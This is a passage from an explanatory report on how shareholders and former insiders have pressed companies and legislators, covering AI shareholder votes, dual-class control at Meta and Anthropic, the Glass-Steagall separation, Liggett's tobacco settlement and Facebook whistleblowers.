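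More than a dozen state treasurers objected to the proposed change, and the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* notes that no state now requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals. In December, McRitchie's *Lobby Day* (2026) set out arguments against the change for investors to take to Congress. Leaving shareholder proposal rules to the states could also mean much higher ownership thresholds. Texas already lets some companies require filers to own $1 million of shares or 3% of the company. Exxon's shareholders voted in 2026 to move its legal home there, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). Companies can choose to be more generous, and Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

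### Apple's children and Meta's founder

Investors can also press a company without a vote. In January 2018 the activist fund JANA Partners and CalSTRS, which together held about $2 billion of Apple shares, published a letter asking Apple to study children's phone use and give parents better controls. They cited research linking heavy use to poor sleep and depression, and argued that these steps would be good for Apple's business as well as for children.

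Apple replied within days that it had new parental features planned. In June it announced Screen Time, which lets parents limit how long children use particular apps. Apple may already have been working on this, so the letter's effect is uncertain. The request also put little of Apple's revenue at risk, because Apple earned its money from selling phones and didn't depend on how long people looked at them. JANA and CalSTRS weren't asking Apple to support a law, and a company that fixes a problem itself may even reduce the demand for one.

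The same letter to Facebook would have threatened its advertising revenue, and the investors could not have outvoted its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook, now called Meta, has dual-class shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Zuckerberg owns, carry ten. He owns about 13% of the company but controls about 61% of the votes.

As a simplified example, suppose a company has 1,000 shares and its founder holds 130 of them with ten votes each. The founder has 1,300 votes and everyone else has 870, or about 40% of the total. If the founder opposed a proposal, it would lose even if every other shareholder supported it. If that proposal got 26% of all votes, it would have the support of 65% of the votes the founder doesn't control (26 / 40 = 0.65).

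The usual headline about a defeated proposal is therefore misleading at such companies. Meta's shareholders defeated all ten proposals at its 2026 meeting "by wide margins", according to Barchart, including ones on voting rights and the use of data in AI. Palantir is a data analysis company whose founders control just under half the votes. A nun whose congregation filed a proposal there for a human rights assessment said that 56% of investors outside the company had backed it, which isn't enough to win at Palantir.

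Defenders of founder control say it protects long-term plans from impatient investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that offer them some support. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may accept unequal votes only from companies they already expect to do well. The arrangement has become common, and 15 of the 31 American technology listings in 2025 used it.

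### Votes on AI

In 2026 the number of AI proposals at the biggest technology companies reached double digits for the first time, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. The proposals with the most support linked AI to accountability, transparency and long-term risk. None of the well-known proposals has won a majority. The last column of the table assumes that the founders of Alphabet and Meta voted against the proposals.

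| Company and meeting | Request | Share of all votes | Share of votes founders don't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 38% | Same |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where its AI training data comes from | About 36% | Same |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on whether its human rights checks work | Over 26% | Same |
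| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | About 36% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | About 43% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | New board committee on AI | About 10% | Same |

Outside investors supported the Alphabet and Meta proposals about as much as Apple's, even though their overall vote totals were much lower. The Amazon proposal did worse, perhaps because investors are more willing to ask for information than to redesign a board. Another proposal for stronger board oversight of AI's human rights risks failed at Amazon in 2025, as GeekWire reported. Investors don't support every AI proposal. One at IBM, which has no controlling founder, got only 2.4% of the vote in 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

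In 2026 investors also asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta how they would keep their climate promises given the electricity AI needs. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that all three boards told shareholders to vote no, saying the companies already disclosed enough. Amazon's and Meta's shareholders passed no proposals of any kind that year.

Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on December 8, 2026 on the human rights proposal, which concerns customers, such as armed forces, who might use Microsoft's AI and cloud services to commit abuses. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the filers now own more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. That is still a tiny fraction of Microsoft, so the filers, led by a Catholic religious order, depend on the large funds as much as Engine No. 1 did. The SEC now also proposes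 to abolish the type of notice in which they published their case.

These proposals are mostly about products and operations, so a company could grant every request in the table and keep lobbying against AI laws. The Chevron and Exxon proposals on lobbying are closer models for an investor who wants to change a company's politics, though similar proposals at technology companies have failed as well.

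### Investors in private AI companies

Rule 14a-8 doesn't apply to private companies, which don't send out proxy statements. Their investors have whatever rights they negotiated, which may include a board seat, regular financial information or a veto over a sale. An ordinary shareholder may get none of these and often can't sell without the company's permission.

Investing in a company doesn't guarantee voting rights. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only just before the public did. Altman returned within five days, after most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft's considerable influence came from its ability to hire the staff and supply the computers, which small investors could not do. Since OpenAI's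 restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation with about a quarter of the shares has appointed the company's directors.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold its big partners non-voting shares, and its agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). There are good reasons to limit investors' power if they would press a company to release unsafe products. But the people appointed to guard a company's mission may also override investors and do harm, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard described in Fortune (2026). By the article's count, three companies have ever appointed such guardians, and two of them have already had a crisis. In another law review article, Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. That would address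 the risk of unsafe products directly, but it wouldn't give dissenting investors any more say.

Investors in a private company also have reason to keep quiet. Popular AI companies can choose who buys their shares, so an investor who criticizes one in public may not be allowed to invest in its next funding round.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), which made it the largest listing so far. The company sold another $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies.

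A listed company has to disclose more to the public than a private one, including audited results and the main risks to its business, and it can be sued if it misleads investors. It also holds an annual shareholder vote, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual set of share classes that determines how much influence that vote has.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
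| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% together |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

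The trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company. The company warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. A founder could give away almost all of their shares without losing any control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would leave the founders in charge for as long as enough of them stay.

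Public shareholders can decide a vote only when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their 50.1%. In that case, Lichtenberg explains, the founders' share splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal that won a majority of Class A votes would pass.

This control means the founders could support a law that would cost the company billions, or drop that support, and shareholders who objected because of the money or because of safety couldn't stop them. Someone who disagrees can still file a proposal, and winning 26% of all votes would be embarrassing for the founders because it would mean that about 52% of Class A votes were in favor. But a person who bought shares on the first day has to hold $25,000 of them for a year before filing, and by then the SEC may have abolished the rule that lets shareholders file proposals.

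OpenAI is further from listing. In June 2026 it filed confidential paperwork for an IPO (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026), but in November its president, Greg Brockman, said only that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Because the paperwork is confidential, investors can't yet tell whether OpenAI's public shareholders will have more votes than Anthropic's.

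## Bankers who turned against their own model: why timing and detail matter

Two American bankers, 79 years apart, asked Congress for much the same change in the law. On March 8, 1933, Winthrop Aldrich, the head of Chase National Bank, called for separating commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. President Roosevelt signed a law containing some of Aldrich's terms 100 days later. On July 25, 2012, Sanford Weill, who had built Citigroup and then retired, made a similar call on television. A year later, four senators introduced a bill to restore the separation, but it never left committee.

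### A bill that was stuck

For years federal law kept nationally chartered banks out of most of the securities business, so the big ones did it through sister companies called securities affiliates. In 1917 Chase funded the Chase Securities Corporation with what was in effect a special dividend, so the bank's shareholders owned both companies in the same proportions, according to the U.S. Senate's *Stock Exchange Practices*. From 1930 Chase printed the two companies' share certificates on opposite sides of the same sheet. The affiliate made $41 million in 16 years. By 1930 commercial banks were underwriting 54% of new securities, buying them from issuers to resell, according to Shughart's *A Public Choice Perspective of the Banking Act of 1933* (1988).

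Senator Carter Glass, a Virginia Democrat, introduced his first bill to regulate the affiliates in June 1930. At hearings the next year, eight witnesses favored complete separation and 16, most of them from large commercial banks, opposed it. Glass rewrote the bill twice in 1932, but it made no further progress that year.

Then the politics changed within a few weeks. In February 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, the lawyer running a Senate investigation of the stock market, questioned the heads of National City Bank, and its chairman resigned. Roosevelt took office on March 4 and closed every bank in the country two days later. On March 7 National City said it would give up its affiliate, and Aldrich spoke the next day.

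### What Aldrich added

Glass's bill separated chartered banks from their affiliates. According to Tabarrok's *Separation of Commercial and Investment Banking* (1998), Aldrich supported the bill but said it didn't go far enough. He wanted the government to regulate private banks, which were partnerships without a bank charter, as heavily as commercial banks, and to make them choose between deposits and securities. He also wanted to bar anyone from being a director of both a bank and a securities firm. The obvious target was J.P. Morgan & Company, a private bank that held large companies' deposits and sold their bonds.

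Aldrich spent March traveling between New York and Washington to see Roosevelt, Glass and the commerce secretary, Daniel Roper, who wrote to Glass's committee in support. Tabarrok concludes that Glass reluctantly let Aldrich draft two sections of the Act. Kregel (2010), in *No Going Back*, credits Aldrich with only one of them, section 21, and notes that most of the Act's main elements had been discussed for years.

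| Section of the 1933 Act | What it prohibited | Origin | After Congress's 1999 reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Banks underwriting most securities or buying shares for themselves | Glass's earlier bills | Still in force |
| 20 | Banks having affiliates that dealt mainly in securities | Glass's earlier bills | Repealed |
| 21 | Securities dealers taking deposits | Aldrich | Still in force |
| 32 | Banks sharing directors or officers with securities dealers | Aldrich, according to Tabarrok | Repealed |

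Private bankers had a year to make the choice, which the news magazine Time described as a new requirement. J.P. Morgan kept its deposits, and some of its partners left in 1935 to found the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Section 32 had an effect sooner. Time's *Banking Week* reported that directors were leaving nearly all the big banks to comply with it.

### Historians on his motive

Aldrich's sister had married John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family was a major force in banking and a rival of the Morgans. Tabarrok argues that Aldrich was raising rivals' costs. Separating commercial and investment banking would cost Chase something, but its securities affiliate was losing its value in the Depression, while Morgan's business depended on combining the two. Ten of Morgan's 20 partners sat on the board of at least one commercial bank. The *New York Times* immediately reported that the plan struck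 directly at Morgan's position. Chase ended its securities business in May, a month before the law required anything.

Shughart thinks the whole industry gained because the Act worked like an agreement to divide a market, ending commercial banks' competition in underwriting and investment banks' competition for deposits. More than 200 banks had left the securities business since 1929, and by April the American Bankers Association, the commercial banks' trade association, wanted Congress to pass Glass's bill immediately. Shughart's account explains why the banks stopped resisting better than it explains why Aldrich went further than Glass, since Morgan plainly didn't want the deal.

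Aldrich may also have wanted to protect Chase from Pecora. The investigation of Chase was only delayed, though Tabarrok writes that it was soon dropped. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Stock Exchange Practices* (1933) devotes more than 460 pages to hearings on Chase's affiliate that October. The hearings showed that Albert Wiggin, Aldrich's predecessor, had made over $10 million by trading in Chase's own shares, and Aldrich condemned the practice before the committee. According to a wire report in the Southland Times, *American Banking* (1933), Aldrich was back in Washington in late November to ask for a more complete separation. He had already won the clauses that hurt Morgan by then, so this is some evidence that he believed in the policy, although stricter rules might have hurt Morgan further.

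It is less clear that the public needed the separation. Pecora had strong evidence of conflicts of interest. Banks sent depositors who asked for investment advice to affiliates that had their own securities to sell, and Wilmarth's *Prelude to Glass-Steagall* documents such abuses at National City and Chase. The evidence that affiliates made banks fail is much weaker. Shughart cites the economic historian Eugene White, who found that 26.3% of national banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but only 6.5% of the 62 that had affiliates in 1929. Banks with affiliates were usually larger, and most of the failures were small rural banks, but White found that having an affiliate seemed to reduce the risk of failure even after he allowed for other differences. Aldrich may have helped write a law that protected customers from bad advice better than it kept banks open.

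### Weill's interview

Weill helped undo Aldrich's work before he came to support it. In 1998 he merged his company, Travelers, with the bank Citicorp to create Citigroup. Goff (2012) recalls in *Huh?* that the merger could last only if Congress changed the law. In 1999 Congress repealed sections 20 and 32. Weill once called himself the "shatterer of Glass-Steagall", according to WBUR (2012).

Thirteen years later, Weill told CNBC that banks should take deposits and leave investment banking to others, so that they wouldn't put taxpayers' money at risk. He was 79 and no longer ran anything at Citigroup. Rexrode (2012), in *Citigroup's ex-CEO does an about-face on big banks*, pointed out that the people running the big banks were telling regulators the opposite. Gandel (2012), in *Questioning Weill's big bank break-up pay day*, noted that Weill also expected the separated companies to be more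 profitable, which makes it harder to call his proposal a sacrifice.

The 21st Century Glass-Steagall Act followed on July 11, 2013, sponsored by Senators Elizabeth Warren, John McCain, Maria Cantwell and Angus King. The bill would have separated banks with federally insured accounts from investment banking, insurance, hedge funds and dealing in swaps, a kind of derivative, according to *Senators Warren, McCain, Cantwell and King Introduce 21st Century Glass-Steagall Act* (2013), from King's office. But McCain and Cantwell had introduced a bill in December 2009 to restore sections 20 and 32, so they didn't need to get the idea from Weill.

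The Senate sent the 2013 bill to the Banking Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *21st Century Glass-Steagall Act of 2013* (2013) lists no later action. Regulators were still putting the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 into effect, and few wanted to start again. An article on the website of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, quoted the analyst Edward Mills: "Absent another crisis or lightning striking, there's little chance". The sponsors tried again in 2015, and the Republican Party endorsed the idea in its 2016 platform, but Congress still didn't vote on the bill.

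Weill's best opportunity to speak out was in the spring of 2010, when Dodd-Frank was on the Senate floor. That May, senators voted 61 to 33 against an amendment that would have limited the size of the biggest banks. Weill, who had built the biggest of them, could have appealed to senators before that vote, though he might not have changed the outcome.

### Reed, Buffett and the Volcker Rule

John Reed, who ran Citicorp and then ran Citigroup with Weill, changed his mind sooner. In October 2009 he wrote to the *New York Times* in favor of dividing up banking, and a few weeks later he apologized in a Bloomberg interview for his part in creating Citigroup. He wanted Congress to require banks to hold more capital and to ban companies that take deposits from trading in shares and bonds, proposals precise enough to write into a bill. On February 4, 2010, he testified to the Senate Banking Committee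 while it was still writing its version of Dodd-Frank.

Reed therefore reached legislators in time and with a definite proposal, but he still didn't get the separation he wanted. The Obama administration opposed bringing back Glass-Steagall and had chosen a narrower measure that Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had been urging for months. Volcker wanted to ban commercial banks from proprietary trading, which is speculating with their own money, and from owning hedge funds or private equity funds. Obama announced the plan in January 2010, when he was under pressure to be tougher on Wall Street, according to the International Business Times' *Cheap cigars, politics and the Volcker Rule*.

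Volcker recruited other financiers of his generation to call for tougher regulation. Uchitelle (2010), in *Elder Law*, named the investor George Soros, John Bogle, who founded the fund company Vanguard, and the former Wall Street executives Nicholas Brady and William Donaldson, along with Reed. He contrasted them with Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who was lobbying Congress against new rules. The article appeared almost four weeks after Obama announced the plan, so their support is unlikely to explain why he adopted it, though it may have helped the plan survive in Congress.

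The rule that became law was weaker. Hambrecht (2011), in *Making the Volcker Rule Work for America*, complained that Congress had turned a direct ban into permission to trade within limits. Banks could also put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. Negotiators allowed this partly to win over Scott Brown, the new Republican senator from Massachusetts. The Senate passed the final bill with exactly 60 votes, and because Brown's vote was necessary, he had more influence on the text than the group of famous retired financiers did.

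Hambrecht, himself an investment banker, wrote his paper in November 2011, while regulators were still turning the law into detailed rules, and offered them an alternative to its exemptions. This was 16 months after the law passed, which is late by the usual timetable, but You's findings on how much lobbying happens after a bill passes suggest that it was a sensible time to make a detailed proposal.

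Warren Buffett warned about derivatives too early to affect their regulation. In his letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders for 2002, he called them "financial weapons of mass destruction". Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Buffett knew the business because Berkshire had acquired a derivatives dealer along with the insurer General Re and had failed to sell it, as *Derivatives are "time bombs", warns Buffett* reported. But Congress had exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation in 2000 and had no plans to reopen the question. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, thought derivatives made a crisis less likely, according to The Seattle Times' *Derivatives divide financial sages Greenspan, Buffet* (2003).

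Buffett also gave legislators nothing to enact. In the text of the letter on FinTools, he says that governments had found no effective way to control or even monitor the risks, but he doesn't suggest one. Congress finally regulated derivatives in 2010, after the crisis had confirmed much of his warning. By then Berkshire was lobbying for a specific clause that would spare its existing contracts from new collateral requirements.

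| Dissenter | Position at the time | State of the law | How far the proposal got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich, March 1933 | Serving head of Chase | Bill still in draft | The text of the Act |
| Buffett, early 2003 | Serving head of Berkshire | No bill | Public debate only |
| Reed, 2009–10 | Retired | Bill still in draft | A Senate hearing, but not the text |
| Volcker's supporters, early 2010 | Mostly retired | Bill still in draft | The Act, in a weaker form and mainly through Volcker and Obama |
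| Hambrecht, November 2011 | Serving head of an investment bank | Agencies writing rules | A paper written for the rule-making stage |
| Weill, July 2012 | Retired | Two years after the Act | A similar bill, which got no vote |

### Was it just the crisis?

Aldrich may have succeeded because the banking system had collapsed. In 1933, 4,000 American banks failed, about one in five, and depositors lost $2.15 for every $100 in the country's banks. When Weill called for a drastic remedy in 2012, the panic had passed. That year 51 banks failed out of more than 7,000, and federal insurance, which the 1933 Act had created, protected most of their depositors.

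*The Rise and Fall of Glass-Steagall* treats the separation of commercial and investment banking as certain to pass, partly because of Pecora's hearings. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* dates the collapse of opposition to Glass's bill to February 1933, before Aldrich had said anything. Shughart, by contrast, credits Aldrich's announcement with ending a deadlock. The announcement came one day after National City's and in the same week as the bank closures, so nobody can say with much confidence how much it helped the bill.

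A severe crisis wasn't enough on its own. Nearly 10% of American banks failed in 1931, but Glass's bill stalled in 1932. Congress wrote Dodd-Frank soon after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, but declined to bring back the old separation even though Reed had asked for it.

The crisis also doesn't easily explain the terms. According to Tabarrok, drafts before Aldrich's lobbying covered only national banks, and Glass didn't want to regulate private ones. Chernow, in *The House of Morgan* (2001), reports that Glass later told his close friend Russell Leffingwell, a Morgan partner, that Aldrich had drafted the provision on private banks and that Roosevelt had foisted it on Glass. Glass had reason to blame someone else when explaining himself to a Morgan partner, but the provision does match what Aldrich had publicly asked for.

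Roosevelt might have gone after Morgan without Aldrich's help. He had refused to let Glass bring Morgan men into the Treasury, and in May Pecora revealed that none of the bank's partners had paid income tax in 1931 or 1932. Chernow thinks public anger then made it impossible to delete the provision, but the provision already existed by that point. Congress probably passed a separation law in 1933 because of the crisis, and Aldrich was probably responsible for much of the law's reach over private banks.

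### What made the difference

Having a bill still under debate seems to matter most, because it gave Aldrich a text to amend and a deadline. Buffett had neither. Detail matters next, because a legislator can put a clause into a draft but can't do much with a warning. Aldrich, a lawyer by training, was again proposing specific changes to the Act at the hearings that autumn, according to Time.

Because Aldrich still ran Chase, he could close its affiliate, which showed that a large bank could live with the rule. Weill no longer ran Citigroup and couldn't commit it to anything. Running a bank can't be essential, though, since Volcker didn't run one and his proposal became law. Allies in government seem more necessary. Aldrich had Roosevelt and Roper, and Volcker had Obama. Reed had a hearing, but the administration preferred another plan. This ranking is a judgment that another crisis could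 easily overturn, because there are so few cases and Aldrich had every advantage at once.

The conditions also conflict with one another. In *Reed Says 'I'm Sorry' for Role in Creating Citigroup*, Reed explained his earlier support for repealing Glass-Steagall by saying that people running a company do what they think is right for its stockholders, and added, "Right now I'm looking at this as a citizen." Serving executives can speak while Congress is considering a bill and show that their company will comply, but they are most likely to do so when the rule suits the company, as it suited Chase. Congress has often finished writing the law by the time they retire and can speak as citizens.

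## Opinions and documents: tobacco and social media

Most of the bankers who turned against their own business model could offer Congress only their judgment. A senator who doubted John Reed's view of Citigroup had nothing to check it against. Some dissenters in tobacco and social media also offered only opinions, but others supplied company records, whose credibility depends less on the speaker's character.

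### Liggett breaks ranks

In April 1994 the heads of the big American cigarette companies swore to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that it was. But the companies had never paid damages to a smoker, partly because they fought every case until the plaintiffs ran out of money.

Later that year, internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson became public. A paralegal working for the company had taken them, and a set arrived unrequested at the office of the researcher Stanton Glantz. The papers showed that the company had known nicotine was addictive. Mississippi had sued cigarette manufacturers in May to recover the cost of treating poor smokers, and other states followed.

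Liggett, which made Chesterfield and L&M, was the smallest of the big cigarette companies, with 2% of the market. Bennett LeBow owned 56.5% of its parent, Brooke Group. In March 1996 Brooke Group settled a class action by smokers and then lawsuits by five states. It accepted Food and Drug Administration regulation and promised to stop marketing to minors and to help the states against its competitors.

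A year later Liggett settled with 22 states, admitting that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. It also agreed to hand over documents, let its employees testify, and pay the states a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years, according to The New York Times' *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer* (1997). Arizona's attorney general compared Liggett to a defendant "turning state's evidence", as The Irish Times' *Tobacco group breaks ranks* reported.

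The promised payments were worth almost nothing. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) puts the parent company's 1995 earnings at $14 million before interest, taxes and depreciation, and its long-term debt at $407 million. At an interest rate of 10%, interest would have taken about $41 million a year. The attorneys general wanted the documents and the witnesses and didn't expect any money, according to Business Insurance's *Tobacco company breaks ranks* (1997).

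### From Liggett's papers to the 1998 settlement

Scientists learned nothing new from Liggett's admission, but it contradicted the executives' sworn testimony, as Novelli (1997) pointed out in *The Liggett Settlement* for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. In July 1997 LeBow became the first tobacco executive to repeat the admission in testimony, as a witness for flight attendants suing the industry over smoke in aircraft cabins.

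The documents worried Liggett's competitors more. Philip Morris won a temporary court order blocking their release before Liggett had even announced the settlement, The Independent reported. The companies' lawyers had planned the industry's defense together for years, and the competitors argued that these discussions were privileged, or legally confidential, so Liggett couldn't release them alone. But privilege doesn't protect legal advice that a client uses to commit fraud. Liggett filed the disputed papers with courts around the country and explained why it thought the attorneys general should have them. A court-appointed official in Minnesota's lawsuit held a hearing on them in July 1997. The next spring, the judge ordered the industry to hand over about 39,000 documents that it had called privileged.

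Dahiya and Yermack found that Philip Morris, RJR Nabisco and Loews, which owned Lorillard, together lost about $12 billion of market value in the three days around Liggett's second settlement, after adjusting for movements in the whole market. They lost more than around any later event in the negotiations. Within four weeks the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the big companies were negotiating with the states. In June 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years in return for protection from class actions.

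The other tobacco companies had reasons besides Liggett to negotiate. In August 1996 a Florida jury had awarded $750,000 in the first personal injury case in which the stolen Brown & Williamson papers were admitted as evidence, and by June 1997, 39 states were suing. Liggett probably brought the negotiations forward but is unlikely to have caused them.

The agreement needed an act of Congress, because only Congress could limit the lawsuits. Senator John McCain's bill raised the cost to $516 billion, the companies withdrew their support in April 1998, and the Senate shelved the bill in June. The state lawsuits continued, and Minnesota settled in May for $6.5 billion. In November the companies agreed to pay 46 other states $206 billion over 25 years. The November agreement didn't need Congress, but it didn't protect the companies from smokers' own lawsuits.

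The November agreement regulated the industry by contract, banning cigarette billboards and cartoon characters in advertising and dissolving the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. It also made the main companies put their internal documents online. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the collections hold about 40 million pages, and Liggett did not have to post its own documents. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* attributes the large increase in available documents to Minnesota's settlement. The public archive therefore consists mostly of records that the states forced Liggett's competitors to release.

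In 2006, long after the settlement, federal judge Gladys Kessler relied heavily on those records when she ruled that the main cigarette companies had broken racketeering law. The 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco cites her findings on marketing to young people.

### What LeBow gained

LeBow had bought Liggett in 1986, mostly with borrowed money. When he settled in March 1996, he and the investor Carl Icahn were trying to take control of RJR Nabisco's board and merge its tobacco business with Liggett. The settlement terms would have covered any company that merged with Liggett, as long as that company had no more than 30% of the market, and RJR had 28%. LeBow hoped that RJR's shareholders would want the same cheap deal, but they sided with their managers in April.

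LeBow also feared bankruptcy. If a single state had won its case, Liggett's share of the damages could have put the company out of business, according to PBS. Dahiya and Yermack add that Liggett received only a tiny part of the benefit of the industry's united defense, while its creditors would have borne most of the cost if leaving that defense had failed. They are surprised that Philip Morris didn't buy LeBow out years earlier.

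LeBow later profited from breaking with the industry. McCain's bill would have exempted companies with under 3% of the market from a charge of $1.10 a pack, a clause worth up to $600 million a year to Brooke Group, Liggett's parent. After the bill died, the states refused to sign a general settlement while Liggett kept its easier terms, because Liggett could have undercut its competitors. Philip Morris therefore paid $300 million for three minor Liggett brands, and LeBow joined the settlement. A dollar invested in Brooke Group in August 1995 had grown to $4.35 by September 1999, while a dollar in Philip Morris had grown to $1.71.

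LeBow's admission is weak evidence that he was sincere, since an insincere owner in his position would have done the same. His sincerity hardly mattered to the states, because they could check his documents against the industry's testimony. But his rewards harmed public health, because Liggett avoided payments of about 40 cents a pack as long as its market share stayed below 1.67%, so it could sell cigarettes more cheaply than its competitors.

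### Facebook's early critics

The first well-known insiders to turn against Facebook offered little beyond their own recollections. In November 2017 Sean Parker, the company's first president, said its founders had set out to take as much of people's time and attention as possible, and had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. It was new for an insider to describe this as intentional. The same month, Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led user growth at Facebook until 2011, told Stanford students that he felt great guilt about the company's effect on society. Facebook replied that he had been gone for more than six years, and he soon added that he thought the company was a force for good. Journalists quoted both men for years, but neither gave regulators anything they could act on.

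Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who had advised Mark Zuckerberg, privately warned him shortly before the 2016 election that people were using the platform to do harm. When little changed, McNamee went public and helped brief members of Congress before their hearings on Russian interference. He knew little about Facebook's internal workings by then, but he could explain its business to legislators who already wanted to challenge it. This fits the theory that lobbying works mainly as a subsidy to allied legislators.

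Brian Acton, who co-founded the messaging service WhatsApp, gave up the most. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, and by leaving early, in 2017, he lost shares worth about $850 million. In March 2018 he urged people to delete Facebook. That September he also disclosed relevant facts, telling *Forbes* that the company had coached him to tell European regulators that combining WhatsApp's data with Facebook's would be very difficult. Facebook later linked the accounts, and in May 2017 the European Commission fined it €110 million for giving misleading information about this. Acton's account came 16 months after the fine, too late to help.

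### The call to break up Facebook

Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook and left in 2007, made the most detailed proposal. In May 2019 he argued in the *New York Times* that the government should undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and ban further acquisitions for several years. He also wanted a new agency to regulate technology companies. Facebook answered that the internet needed new rules, which it was already campaigning for. Hughes and two law professors then presented the case for a breakup to federal and state officials.

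The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, was already investigating. In December 2020 it and 46 states sued. They relied on emails the FTC had obtained through its legal powers, including one from 2008 in which Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". Hughes may have encouraged the officials, but he hadn't supplied their evidence.

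The FTC lost at trial in 2025 despite the emails and testimony from Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, that Zuckerberg had denied Instagram resources after buying it. The old emails were good evidence of what Zuckerberg had wanted, but they couldn't settle whether the company, by then called Meta, still had a monopoly, which the FTC had to prove. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved it, because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

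### Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on protecting elections, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left Facebook in May 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them that September. The pages included a slide in which company researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Other pages described a program that exempted prominent users from some of the company's rules.

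People had suspected most of this. The documents proved that Facebook's own researchers had told managers about it, so the company could no longer claim it didn't know.

Facebook objected that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It added that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The objection is partly fair, since the research relied on people's impressions and couldn't show that Instagram caused anything. But the slides were public, so outsiders could judge the evidence for themselves, which they couldn't do with Parker's memories.

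Two weeks after the first article, Facebook suspended its plan for an Instagram for children under 13. Attorneys general from 44 states and territories had asked it in May to drop the plan, without success. The suspension is the clearest quick result of any disclosure in the industry.

### Béjar and Wynn-Williams

Arturo Béjar was a director of engineering at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019. He helped run surveys that asked Instagram users what had happened to them in the previous week. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances. Meta usually published the share of viewed posts that broke its rules, which was very small. The two measures differ because a message can upset a 14-year-old without breaking any rule.

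On October 5, 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed the figures to Zuckerberg and other executives. He told a Senate subcommittee about the email in November 2023, after most states had already sued Meta. His account helps lawyers prove that the company's leaders knew about the harm, because it includes a number and a date by which they had it. The states later used him as a witness.

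Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, testified to another Senate subcommittee in April 2025, after an arbitrator barred her from promoting her memoir. She said that Facebook had built censorship tools for China, briefed Chinese officials on AI, and helped advertisers reach teenagers when they felt worthless. Meta called her claims false. Newspapers had reported on a censorship tool in 2016 and on a leaked paper about insecure teenagers in 2017, so she mainly added the account of someone who had been in the meetings. She had also filed internal documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Senators demanded records from Meta, but no rule or verdict appears to depend on her evidence.

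### Legislatures in Washington, Brussels and London

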